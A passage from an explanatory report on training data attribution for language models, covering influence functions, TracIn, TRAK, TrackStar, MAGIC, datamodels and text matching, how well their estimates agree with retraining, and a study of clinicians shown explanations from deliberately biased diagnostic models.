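If $\epsilon$ is small, $\Delta$ is small as well. The first term is then approximately $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It records how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The second term is approximately $\epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. Solving for the shift gives

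$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing one means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The last step is to multiply the shift by the gradient of the query's loss:

$$L(q, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(q, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

These gradients are taken with respect to the parameters, not the input as in Integrated Gradients. The gradient on the right describes how the training example pushes the parameters. It is near zero for an example that the model already predicts well, which therefore gets a low score, and large for an outlier. The gradient on the left describes how much the query's loss would change if the parameters moved. The inverse Hessian in the middle converts the push into a movement. The same push moves the parameters a long way where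 the average loss is almost flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply, because moving them there would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

The sign of an influence score can cause confusion. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that Koh and Liang's original score describes the effect of adding weight to a training example, which has the opposite sign to the effect of removing it.

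### Four numbers

The simplest "model" is a single number $\theta$ that estimates the mean of some data. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The estimate is 4, but without the 10 it would be 2, a shift of −2.

The gradient for the example is $4 - 10 = -6$ and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts a shift of $\frac{1}{4} \times (-6) = -1.5$. The true shift is −2. The prediction is too small because the formula uses the curvature of all four losses. Removing the 10 leaves only three quarters of that curvature, and $-1.5 / 0.75$ is exactly −2.

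For a query at 2, the loss falls from 2 to 0 when the 10 is removed, so the true change is −2. The gradient of the loss at 4 is 2, so the predicted change is $2 \times (-1.5) = -3$. This time the predicted fall is too large, because it is calculated using the slope at 4 throughout, whereas the slope flattens as the estimate gets closer to 2.

The formula correctly identifies the 10 as harmful to this query, but gets the size of its effect wrong by half. It is much more accurate when each example has little weight. With 1,000 copies of each number, removing a single 10 shifts the estimate by −0.0015004, and the formula predicts −0.0015. But no single 10 seems to matter much in that case, although the 10s together still move the estimate from 2 to 4. The same problem arose with the two web pages that contained the same warning.

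Koh and Liang also tested the method on errors they had caused deliberately. Their model predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital, and its training data included 24 children under 10, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the 21 who hadn't, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. For one of those children, the four children left in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction as the next most influential patients. The cause wasn't clear from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 inputs had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child.

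### What large models make difficult

The hospital model was a logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. The derivation doesn't strictly apply to neural networks, because their training usually stops before it reaches a minimum and their loss can curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedy, called damping, is to add a constant to the curvature, which also changes the scores. In the example with four numbers, a damping of 0.5 would change the predicted shift from −1.5 to −1.

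The other difficulty is the size of the Hessian. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided forming the matrix by approximating $H^{-1}\nabla L(q, \hat\theta)$ directly, once per query. They then multiplied the result by the gradient of each training example. This is still too slow for a large language model, so later methods simplify the curvature, the gradients or both.

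### Gradient similarity

The most drastic simplification is to leave out the Hessian. The score is then the dot product of the two gradients, which is large if the example and the query pull the parameters in the same direction. This score can be misleading. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help it recognize a 7, although many of them made it worse at this.

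TracIn, the best-known method of this type, is based on what happened during training rather than on what would happen with a different dataset (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, 2020). Whenever training uses an example, the parameters change and the query's loss goes up or down. TracIn credits the example with that change. In the ideal version, where each step uses one example, the credits add up to the total fall in the query's loss over the whole run. The credits in Integrated Gradients also add up to a total change, but along a path through possible inputs instead of a training run.

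Suppose training starts with an estimate of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, so each step moves the estimate by a tenth of the gradient. A first step on the number 10 moves the estimate to 1 and lowers the loss for the query at 2 from 2 to 0.5, so the 10 gets a credit of 1.5. Later, when the estimate has reached 4, another step on the 10 moves it to 4.6 and raises the query's loss from 2 to 3.38, for a credit of −1.38. TracIn adds both credits, while the leave-one-out effect depends only on the final result of training.

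In practice, nobody can measure the loss of every future query at every step. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(q, \theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th checkpoint and $\eta_i$ the learning rate at that time. The choice of checkpoints matters. In a test on handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one, because gradients become small once the model has learned most of its examples.

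Pruthi and colleagues argue that when the data contain near-copies, measuring an example's effect during training is better than measuring the effect of removing it. Removing one copy may change nothing, but TracIn credits each copy for the training steps that used it.

### Compressed gradients

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing one for every training text would take too much space for a large model. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses each gradient by random projection, which makes every entry of the compressed gradient a random mixture of all the original entries. Dot products between compressed gradients stay close to the original ones if enough entries remain. TRAK then treats the network as a logistic regression whose inputs are these gradients, because statisticians already have a good formula for the leave-one-out effect in logistic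 regression. It averages the results over several trained models.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used a related method, TrackStar, on a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million texts in its training data. It processes each text as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the text. For a query, only the tokens of the answer count.
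2. Divide each entry by its typical size during training, so that a few unusually large entries don't dominate.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers.
4. Correct for curvature, using a matrix that records which compressed entries tend to be large together. The matrix also includes gradients from the queries, which reduces the weight of whatever all queries share, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
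5. Rescale the result to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two processed gradients. Compression reduces the index for the whole training set from about $2.9 \times 10^{18}$ numbers to $2.4 \times 10^{13}$, and the index has to be computed only once for all future queries.

The rescaling keeps texts with very large gradients from appearing at the top of every list, but it also discards the size of each gradient. In the example with four numbers, each gradient is a single number, so rescaling would turn every score into +1 or −1. The 10 would still have a negative score, but the scores would no longer show that it affects the estimate six times as much as the 3. TrackStar's scores can therefore rank texts, but they don't estimate how much the output would change.

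### Factored curvature

K-FAC keeps more of the curvature, but it ignores interactions between different layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian would still have a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces this Hessian with two matrices of a million entries each, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. This assumes that the inputs and the gradients are unrelated. A refined version, EK-FAC, adjusts the size of the curvature in each direction. Sindlinger and colleagues say this takes another pass through the training data.

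*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first paper to use EK-FAC for this purpose, and the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. According to the paper, its results concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They can show which texts made a response possible, but not why the assistant, after further training on conversations, gave that response instead of another.

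The case study in *Usable XAI* (2024) uses EK-FAC in the same two steps as Koh and Liang, with 100 candidate texts per query. Searching a full training set requires repeating the second step for every text.

### Following the training run

Influence functions look only at the final parameters, so they can't take into account when the model saw an example. Other methods follow the effect of an example from the step where training used it to the end of the run. Suppose we leave out example $z$ at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the standard approximation of how this changes the query's final loss:

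$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(q, \theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\Big] \nabla L(z, \theta_s).$$

The gradient on the right gives the direction of the change at step $s$. Each factor in the brackets describes how one later step shrinks or enlarges that change, where $H_t$ is the curvature at that step. When we estimate a mean with a learning rate of 0.1, every later step multiplies the change by 0.9. After 20 steps only 12% of it remains, so an example from the start of training may have almost no effect on the final estimate.

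This formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that carries over part of the earlier gradients and rescales each parameter's update separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW.

A direct calculation would need the model's parameters from every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, which needs the parameters from only a few steps. It divides the training run into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature follow the same pattern throughout each one. In the paper's experiments, six checkpoints were enough. SOURCE can also handle training in several stages, so it could treat a text from the medical assistant's pretraining differently from a conversation in its final stage.

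MAGIC calculates the exact derivative of a query's loss through the whole training run. It works backwards from that loss and rebuilds each set of parameters as needed by repeating the training steps since the last saved checkpoint, as *GUILD* (2026) describes. One calculation gives every training example a score, and the user adds up the scores for a group of texts to predict the effect of removing them. Each new query needs a new calculation, but *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to cover many queries at once.

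In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) also point out that most earlier methods explain a training procedure rather than a particular model. Training involves random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples, so the same data can produce different models. These earlier methods predict what would happen on average if a new model were trained without a given example. MAGIC fixes the random choices and predicts how this specific model would have turned out without that example, which is closer to what a user wants to know about an answer.

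The method works only if training is smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so developers may have to modify them first. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes such modifications and reports exact calculations for models with up to 2 billion parameters.

Even an exact derivative only approximates the effect of removing an example. For the four numbers, its error is the same as the influence function's.

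### Retraining on many subsets

Datamodels estimate influence without derivatives. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output for the query, and fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. Each example's weight in the formula is its score. ContextCite does the same with the sentences of retrieved documents, but each of its runs takes only moments, while each datamodels run requires training a model from scratch. Park and colleagues say that accurate scores may require tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. Researchers can reuse the same models for any number of queries.

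Datamodels handle duplicates better than the leave-one-out effect does. If either of two texts is enough to produce the right answer, datamodels credit both, as ContextCite did with the two web pages.

### When only the final model is available

Many people who want to explain a model didn't train it. They may have the weights but no checkpoints and no way to repeat the training. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that these users can't find out what an example contributed during training and can only measure how sensitive the finished model is to it.

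One proposed standard is to continue training the final model on the full dataset and, separately, on the dataset without the example, then compare the query's loss. Subtracting the full-dataset result removes the effect of training for longer, which matters because training stops before the loss reaches a minimum for most networks. Averaging over many random orders of the data reduces the effect of any single order on the result.

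With the four numbers, further training on all the data leaves the estimate at 4. Further training without the 10, at a learning rate of 0.1, lowers the estimate to 3.8 after one step, 2.7 after ten, and eventually 2. The score therefore depends on how long training continues, and Wei and colleagues leave the right length as an open question. Enough further training gives the leave-one-out result in this example, but it may never do so for a neural network. If a language model has memorized a text, it may retain the text even after further training without it, and the text would then get a low score even if it was the only source of the fact.

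Further training also takes a lot of computation. For their image and text models, Wei and colleagues tested 50 examples with 100 random orders each, or 5,000 runs. They see the procedure mainly as a standard for judging methods that need less computation, and show mathematically that gradient similarity and influence functions both approximate it. In their experiments, gradient similarity came closest after a small amount of further training but got worse as training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never came as close as gradient similarity did at its best.

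A related approach trains the model on the answer and measures which training texts this affects. The influence formula allows this because it gives the same result when the training example and the query are swapped. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two copies of the final model. They train one for ten steps to make the answer more probable and the other for ten steps to make it less probable. The training texts whose losses differ most between the copies count as the most influential. The ranking doesn't require gradients of the training texts, but every text has to be run through both copies again for each new answer. Because the score ignores the sign of the difference, it can't distinguish a text that made the answer more probable from one that made it less probable.

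### Text matching

Some tools search the training data for text that resembles the answer. BM25, a standard search method, ranks texts by how many words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, finds word-for-word matches between parts of an answer and the training data of the institute's OLMo models.

Neither BM25 nor exact matching shows that a training text caused the output. BM25 doesn't use the model. An exact match shows that the words were in the training data, but the model could have produced them without that text. For the answer about warfarin, a search would probably find pages that warn against ibuprofen, but the model may have learned more from texts about aspirin and bleeding that never mention ibuprofen. Similarly, Koh and Liang found that a photograph of a dog was among the training images that most helped an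 image classifier recognize a fish.

Chang and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on factual questions. BM25 was better at finding texts that stated the fact, but training the model for one more step on the texts TrackStar found raised the answer's probability more. Many of TrackStar's texts didn't state the fact and instead reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common. But in a similar test on a small model trained on Wikipedia, Berdoz and colleagues found that BM25's top result changed the answer's probability, up or down, by 159% on average, compared with 3.9% for TrackStar's. Their version of TrackStar left out the part of its curvature correction that uses the queries.

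### Access, cost and question

| Method | Question | Needed besides the texts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | What if training had not included this example? | training code | one training run per example |
| Datamodels | How does the output vary with the example across random subsets? | training code | often tens of thousands of training runs |
| EK-FAC | What would a slight change in the example's weight do at a minimum of the loss? | final model | passes through the data for the curvature, then a gradient per example |
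| TracIn | How did the query's loss change when training used the example? | checkpoints, learning rates | a gradient per example and checkpoint |
| TrackStar | Which examples pull the model in the same direction as the query? | final model, optimizer statistics | a gradient per example, stored once |
| SOURCE | What would a slight change in weight do over the course of training? | a few checkpoints, training settings | curvature and gradients at each checkpoint |
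| MAGIC | What would a slight change in weight have done to this specific model? | exact record of a smooth training run | a pass back through training per query |
| Further training | How does the final model react to more training without the example? | final model | many short training runs per example |
| Reversed training | Which examples does training on the answer affect? | final model | two readings of all the texts per query |
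| BM25 | Which texts share words with the query? | nothing | a text search |

Someone with a model's weights but not its training data can still compute gradient scores for other texts, but these wouldn't show what the model learned from. Pruthi and colleagues note that TracIn can score a text that was never in the training data, in which case it estimates the influence the text would have had at the saved checkpoints. A high score is therefore not evidence that the model was trained on the text.

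## Do influence estimates find the training data an output depended on?

For logistic regression, influence estimates usually agree closely with the results of retraining the model without a given training example. For neural networks they often don't, and some early researchers called the estimates "fragile" because their accuracy depended on the network's size, the training settings and the query. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) argues that the estimates are better than this suggests, but that they measure something different from what people usually have in mind.

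### A different question

They traced the disagreement to five sources:

1. Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a small move away from the finished model.
2. Damping, the constant that software adds to the curvature, keeps the parameters close to where they were.
3. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so part of the change after retraining comes from training for longer, not from the missing example.
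4. The formula assumes that the effect of an example is proportional to its weight, which is only approximately true.
5. Software solves the equation that contains the Hessian only approximately.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement in every task Bae and colleagues tried, including image classification and language modelling. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. They therefore say that the formula accurately predicts how the finished model would change if you dropped one example while keeping the model's parameters and predictions close to what they were, rather than how it would change if you retrained it.

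To see the effect of damping, suppose a model estimates the mean of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. Its estimate is 4, and retraining without the 10 gives 2. With a damping of 0.5, the influence formula predicts 3, which is a poor guess. The prediction is fairly close to the result of a different change, in which we remove the 10, keep the weights of the other numbers at a quarter each, and add a penalty of $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times (\theta - 4)^2$ for moving the estimate $\theta$ away from 4. The best estimate is then 2.8.

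Bae and colleagues consider this good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. For the third source, they argue that the estimate is more useful than retraining, because the effect of extra training is only a nuisance. But someone who reads "influential examples" under the warfarin answer will probably assume that the model would have answered differently if it had never seen those texts, and the formula doesn't predict that.

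### Retraining has more than one result

Retraining isn't a perfectly reliable standard either, because its result depends on random choices, such as the starting parameters. Suppose a model stores its estimate of the mean as the sum of two parameters, $a + b$, and a query depends only on $a$. Any pair that adds up to 4 fits the four numbers equally well. Each training step changes both parameters by the same amount, so a run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (2, 2). If we remove the 10 and retrain from (0, 0), the run ends at (1, 1), and $a$ falls from 2 to 1. But if the second run starts at (3, −1), the parameters don't change, because they already add up to 2. Removing the 10 then seems to have raised $a$ from 2 to 3.

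Leave-one-out results are highly sensitive to this kind of randomness, according to a 2025 paper by Mlodozeniec and colleagues that Sindlinger and colleagues cite. Averaging over training runs helps, but the number needed can be huge. Suppose the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a text changes it by 0.001 on average. To get the standard error of the estimated change down to half that effect, researchers would need 80,000 runs with the text and 80,000 without it.

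Deng and colleagues avoided the problem by repeating the same training run with one example left out of a single step. They then compared the actual change in the loss with the estimated change. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate they tried, the rank correlation between the two was 0.84 with their formula for the AdamW optimizer and 0.48 with the standard formula. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation with their formula fell from 0.67 at the lowest learning rate to 0.28 at a rate twelve times higher.

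Errors also build up over the training steps that follow an example, so the estimates are less accurate for texts used early in training. The experiments were short runs that continued training existing models, and pretraining takes far more steps. Deng and colleagues found a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. In their tests, the estimated error had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, so developers could use it to flag the least reliable scores.

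### The linear datamodeling score

The most common test against retraining removes many examples at once. As with datamodels, researchers train a model on each of many random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, often half of it each time. They also add up the influence scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between these sums and the real outputs $f(q, S_j)$ for the query:

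$$\text{LDS}(q) = \rho\Big(\big\{f(q, S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

For the four numbers, suppose the output is the estimated mean. The influence formula predicts that 1, 2, 3 and 10 contribute −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1.5 to it. Of the six subsets of two numbers, 1 and 2 have the lowest total predicted contribution, −1.25, and a mean of 1.5. The numbers 3 and 10 have the highest total, 1.25, and a mean of 6.5. The formula ranks all six pairs in the right order, so its score is a perfect 1. But the predicted difference between these two pairs is 2.5 and the real difference is 5, so a perfect score doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size.

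Unlike the leave-one-out effect, this score can reveal overdetermination, such as when either of two texts is enough to produce the answer. About a quarter of the random halves contain neither text, and a method that gives both texts zero influence can't predict what happens in those subsets. But the sums combine the estimates for a huge number of examples, so a method can do well even if the top three texts on its list, which are all that a user sees, are wrong.

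Computing the score also requires hundreds of retrained models, which Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) say in *DATE-LM* is infeasible for larger language models. MAGIC, the method based on exact derivatives, comes closest to solving the accuracy problem, and Ilyas and Engstrom describe it as near-optimal. But it needs a separate calculation for every query, so Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of their comparison, and a company could hardly run it for every answer its assistant gives.

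### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three methods that need less compute (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC) on four grammatical patterns and a set of facts. For each pattern, they trained one GPT-2-type model on the full data and another on the data without the sentences that contained the pattern. For the facts, they removed the supporting sentences for all the facts that the full model had learned. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the model trained on the reduced data got wrong, then checked whether the methods could find the removed sentences among about 5 million others.

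Each query came with a wrong version, such as "The boy hurt herself" for "The boy hurt himself". The methods ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the wrong one, to cancel out whatever the two versions share. The table shows results for the largest models, which were trained on about 5 billion tokens. The last column is the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the best of the three methods.

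| Property | Accuracy, full data (%) | Accuracy, property removed (%) | Property in top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 86 |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0 | 54.0 | up to 51 |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7 | 44.5 | up to 51 |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30 |
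| Facts, mixed public texts | 18.8 | 15.1 | 35 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5 | 17.3 | 26 |

K-FAC did best on the grammatical patterns and TrackStar on the facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. For rare properties, all of these methods did far better than chance. A fact might have only a few dozen supporting sentences among the 5 million, so a random list would almost never contain one. But if a list of three "influential examples" were as accurate as these lists of ten, only about one of the three would state the fact, on average.

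The 86% comes from a pattern that the model could mostly learn without the removed sentences. Only 68 to 87 of that pattern's 1,000 queries can have met the condition that the first model was right and the second wrong. The "Which girls ran?" result has a different weakness. Both models scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so they may have differed on many of the selected queries by luck.

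Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed and one type of model, so their results may not hold for a current assistant. The little evidence from larger models is no more encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact appeared in EK-FAC's top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

### What the small drop for facts means

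Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 points, but the models knew few of the facts to begin with. On Wikipedia, the full model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts, and the model trained without the supporting sentences did not know 261 of these, a loss of 40%. The overall drop is small because the second model also got about 158 facts right that the first had got wrong. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the models could learn most facts from other sentences.

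Some of these gains arise because the test is multiple choice. Removing sentences about Warsaw also makes the model less likely to choose "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic, so it can choose "Prague" instead. Other changes may be random, since the two models saw their data in different orders. With one seed, we can't tell how many of the 261 losses were also random.

The second model still got about 400 of the facts right. Redundancy could explain this, but so could gaps in the filter, which searched for the names of both entities and may have missed unusual forms. Some right answers may also have been guesses based on general patterns, such as which cities are often the answer to questions about capitals. The experiment suggests some redundancy but can't show how much.

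### When text matching does better

BM25, the search method that only compares words, scored 100% on the "himself" pattern, while K-FAC scored 30%. The correct and wrong versions differ only in the words "himself" and "herself", so BM25 searched for sentences that contain "himself", and nearly all such sentences have the pattern. Its perfect score is a result of how the researchers defined the property and is not evidence about the model.

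The same subtraction put BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 gave nearly the same score to any sentence about France, whether or not it mentioned Paris. It did much better when it searched for the correct statement alone. This helps reconcile the study with the earlier finding by Chang and colleagues that BM25 beats TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact.

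Jiao and colleagues changed the data so that matching words would no longer be enough to find the supporting texts. They replaced names in those texts with related but false ones, such as "Google" for "Microsoft", and trained models on the result. For Pythia, a 1-billion-parameter model, BM25 found 31% of the supporting texts in its top 50 results, while gradient similarity found 49%. They conclude that attribution methods consistently beat simpler ones, but their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model don't fully support this. For Llama, comparing the model's internal activity on two texts did as well as gradient similarity (both found about 63%), and the plain dot product of gradients found only 23%, less than BM25.

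DATE-LM also hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When safe refusals of harmful requests, which look similar to the unsafe conversations, were added, EK-FAC's score on Pythia fell from 0.57 to 0.31. The score of Wildguard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. No method was best at every task in DATE-LM, which also included choosing data for further training.

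### Why repeated facts are hard to trace

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that these benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so nobody can tell why a method does well on one and poorly on another. They therefore varied one property at a time. They taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that only the documents they supplied could be the source.

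TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. The same change reduced EK-FAC's result from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the question's wording reduced TRAK's result to almost zero. BM25, which matches keywords, did well throughout because each invented function had a unique name.

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to the way these methods score a document. The gradient of the usual loss is

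$$\nabla\big(-\ln p\big) = (1 - p)\, \nabla\Big(-\ln \frac{p}{1-p}\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the model has learned the fact well, $p$ is close to 1 for the very token that states it, and the gradient almost disappears. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a factor of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.8. The average over the document then consists mostly of tokens that have nothing to do with the fact.

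They replaced the loss with the log-odds on the right, which removes the factor $1 - p$, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the share that the dot product of gradients found rose from 1% to 100% with these changes. The average gain across six methods was 35 to 72 percentage points.

When 50 documents are interchangeable, each one's leave-one-out effect really is small, so a low score for each isn't necessarily a mistake. The benchmark counts these scores as failures because its standard is whether a document states the fact. Yu and colleagues' correction could therefore make a method better at finding documents that state the fact without making it more faithful.

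Their retraining experiment suggests that correcting the scores also makes them better at finding groups of documents that matter together, at least for single-token answers, the only kind in their own benchmark. Using an older fact-tracing benchmark, they removed the highest-ranked documents together and retrained the model. At the largest number of documents removed, taking out TRAK's picks lowered accuracy by 8% with the usual loss and by 40% with the log-odds. For EK-FAC, the drop rose from 30% to 46% with both changes.

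### Lists that depend on the method

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared how 12 methods ranked 1,000 training documents for each of 35 fine-tuned models. Different families of methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, separate text-comparison models or shared words. Agreement between families was low for every model. Even within the gradient family, the rankings from gradient similarity and from an influence function with curvature had almost no correlation on average.

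Schoenegger and Roth nevertheless found that the scores from one of these two methods could often predict which of two random documents the other would rank higher. They interpret this as agreement about individual documents without agreement about the whole ranking. But Kendall's rank correlation is defined from such pairs, so two methods that order 75% of them the same way have a correlation of 0.5. The prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, which can be negative, so a completely reversed ranking also counts as predictable. The methods probably agree for some queries and give reversed rankings for others, where they would disagree about whether a text made the answer more or less likely.

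People can also manipulate influence scores, at least by trying several methods and reporting the one that supports the claim they want to make.

### Are indirect examples mistakes?

Most of the sentences that K-FAC found for facts on Wikipedia didn't state the fact. Among its top ten results, 66% named only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. About 22% weren't full sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these incomplete sentences to rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Those results are probably errors of the method.

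The others may be real influences. A model trained on thousands of sentences about Paris may be more likely to answer "Paris" to any question, and those sentences would then have contributed to a correct answer about France. Similarly, K-FAC's results for "The boy hurt himself" included sentences like "The boy hurt his knee", which could teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns.

But accuracy on this pattern fell to chance when the sentences with "himself" and similar words were missing, so the indirect sentences weren't enough alone. The model may have needed both kinds, as it would need two web pages that each contain half of a fact. To find out, researchers would have to remove the indirect sentences and train again, which Sindlinger and colleagues didn't do. Until someone runs that test, a user who sees a text about aspirin listed under the warfarin answer can't tell whether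 it reveals something about how the model learned or is a mistake.

Chang and colleagues' experiment with one more training step suggests that some indirect examples do matter, although they may affect a finished model differently than they did during its original training.

### Groups and concepts

If single texts rarely matter on their own, it may be better to score groups of them, such as all pages from one medical website. Removing a group also has a larger effect, which is easier to distinguish from random variation between training runs. But you can't estimate a group's effect by adding up the leave-one-out effects of its texts when any one of several texts would be enough to produce the answer, because each of those effects is zero and so is their sum.

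Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the query instead. They argue that the influence on one particular answer depends too much on its wording. Their method looks for a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil", and estimates which training examples strengthened it:

$$\nabla\big(v \cdot a(q, \hat\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

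Here $a(q, \hat\theta)$ is the model's activity at one layer when it reads the query $q$. The rest is the usual influence formula, with the query's loss replaced by the strength of the trait.

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice about buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free speech. When Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by topic, ordinary influence functions ranked topics such as legal terms and tax relief highest. The method Kowal and colleagues developed ranked crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression highest, and the examples in these topics came mostly from the harmful half of the data.

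Kowal and colleagues also tested the rankings by fine-tuning models on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice, then removing the highest-ranked examples and training again. They report that their method reduced the unwanted trait more than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. A much simpler method, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of about 1,170 seconds. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when it didn't, as with a dataset of faulty mathematics solutions.

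These experiments support using concept-based scores to clean up training data, where the goal is to change a model's general behavior. They are weaker evidence about explanations of a single answer. For the warfarin question, a developer could look for the training texts that strengthened a direction for "caution about medicines". The search might correctly identify those texts even if the model's answer didn't depend on that direction, for example because the model had memorized a sentence about the two drugs. Before using the texts to explain the answer, the developer would have to change the activity along that direction and check that the answer changes too.

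## Do people notice when an explanation is wrong?

Someone who reads the warfarin answer can usually judge only whether the highlights, the citation and the three "influential examples" make sense. An odd explanation might alert them to a wrong answer. Experiments have mostly tested whether explanations help people catch wrong answers, which is a different ability from noticing that a right answer has a false explanation.

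### Clinicians and biased models

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in the medical journal JAMA in which some explanations should have made clinicians suspicious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged real cases of respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. An AI model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that the model used most.

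The researchers had deliberately made some of the models biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Each clinician first judged two cases without AI, with an average accuracy of 73%. The Hospitalist gives the changes from this baseline, in percentage points:

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
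|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to Healthcare Dive, the heatmaps' small benefit for biased models was not statistically significant. The benefit was about the same for the standard model, so there is little sign that clinicians took the odd heatmaps as a warning. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice, because the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease.

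These heatmaps accurately showed that the model relied on signs of age. The clinicians therefore failed to use a correct explanation, which is different from failing to spot a false one. They knew enough medicine to see that bones don't show pneumonia, but nearly 67% of them didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased. The experiment was also an online survey, and clinicians might look more carefully when treating a real patient.

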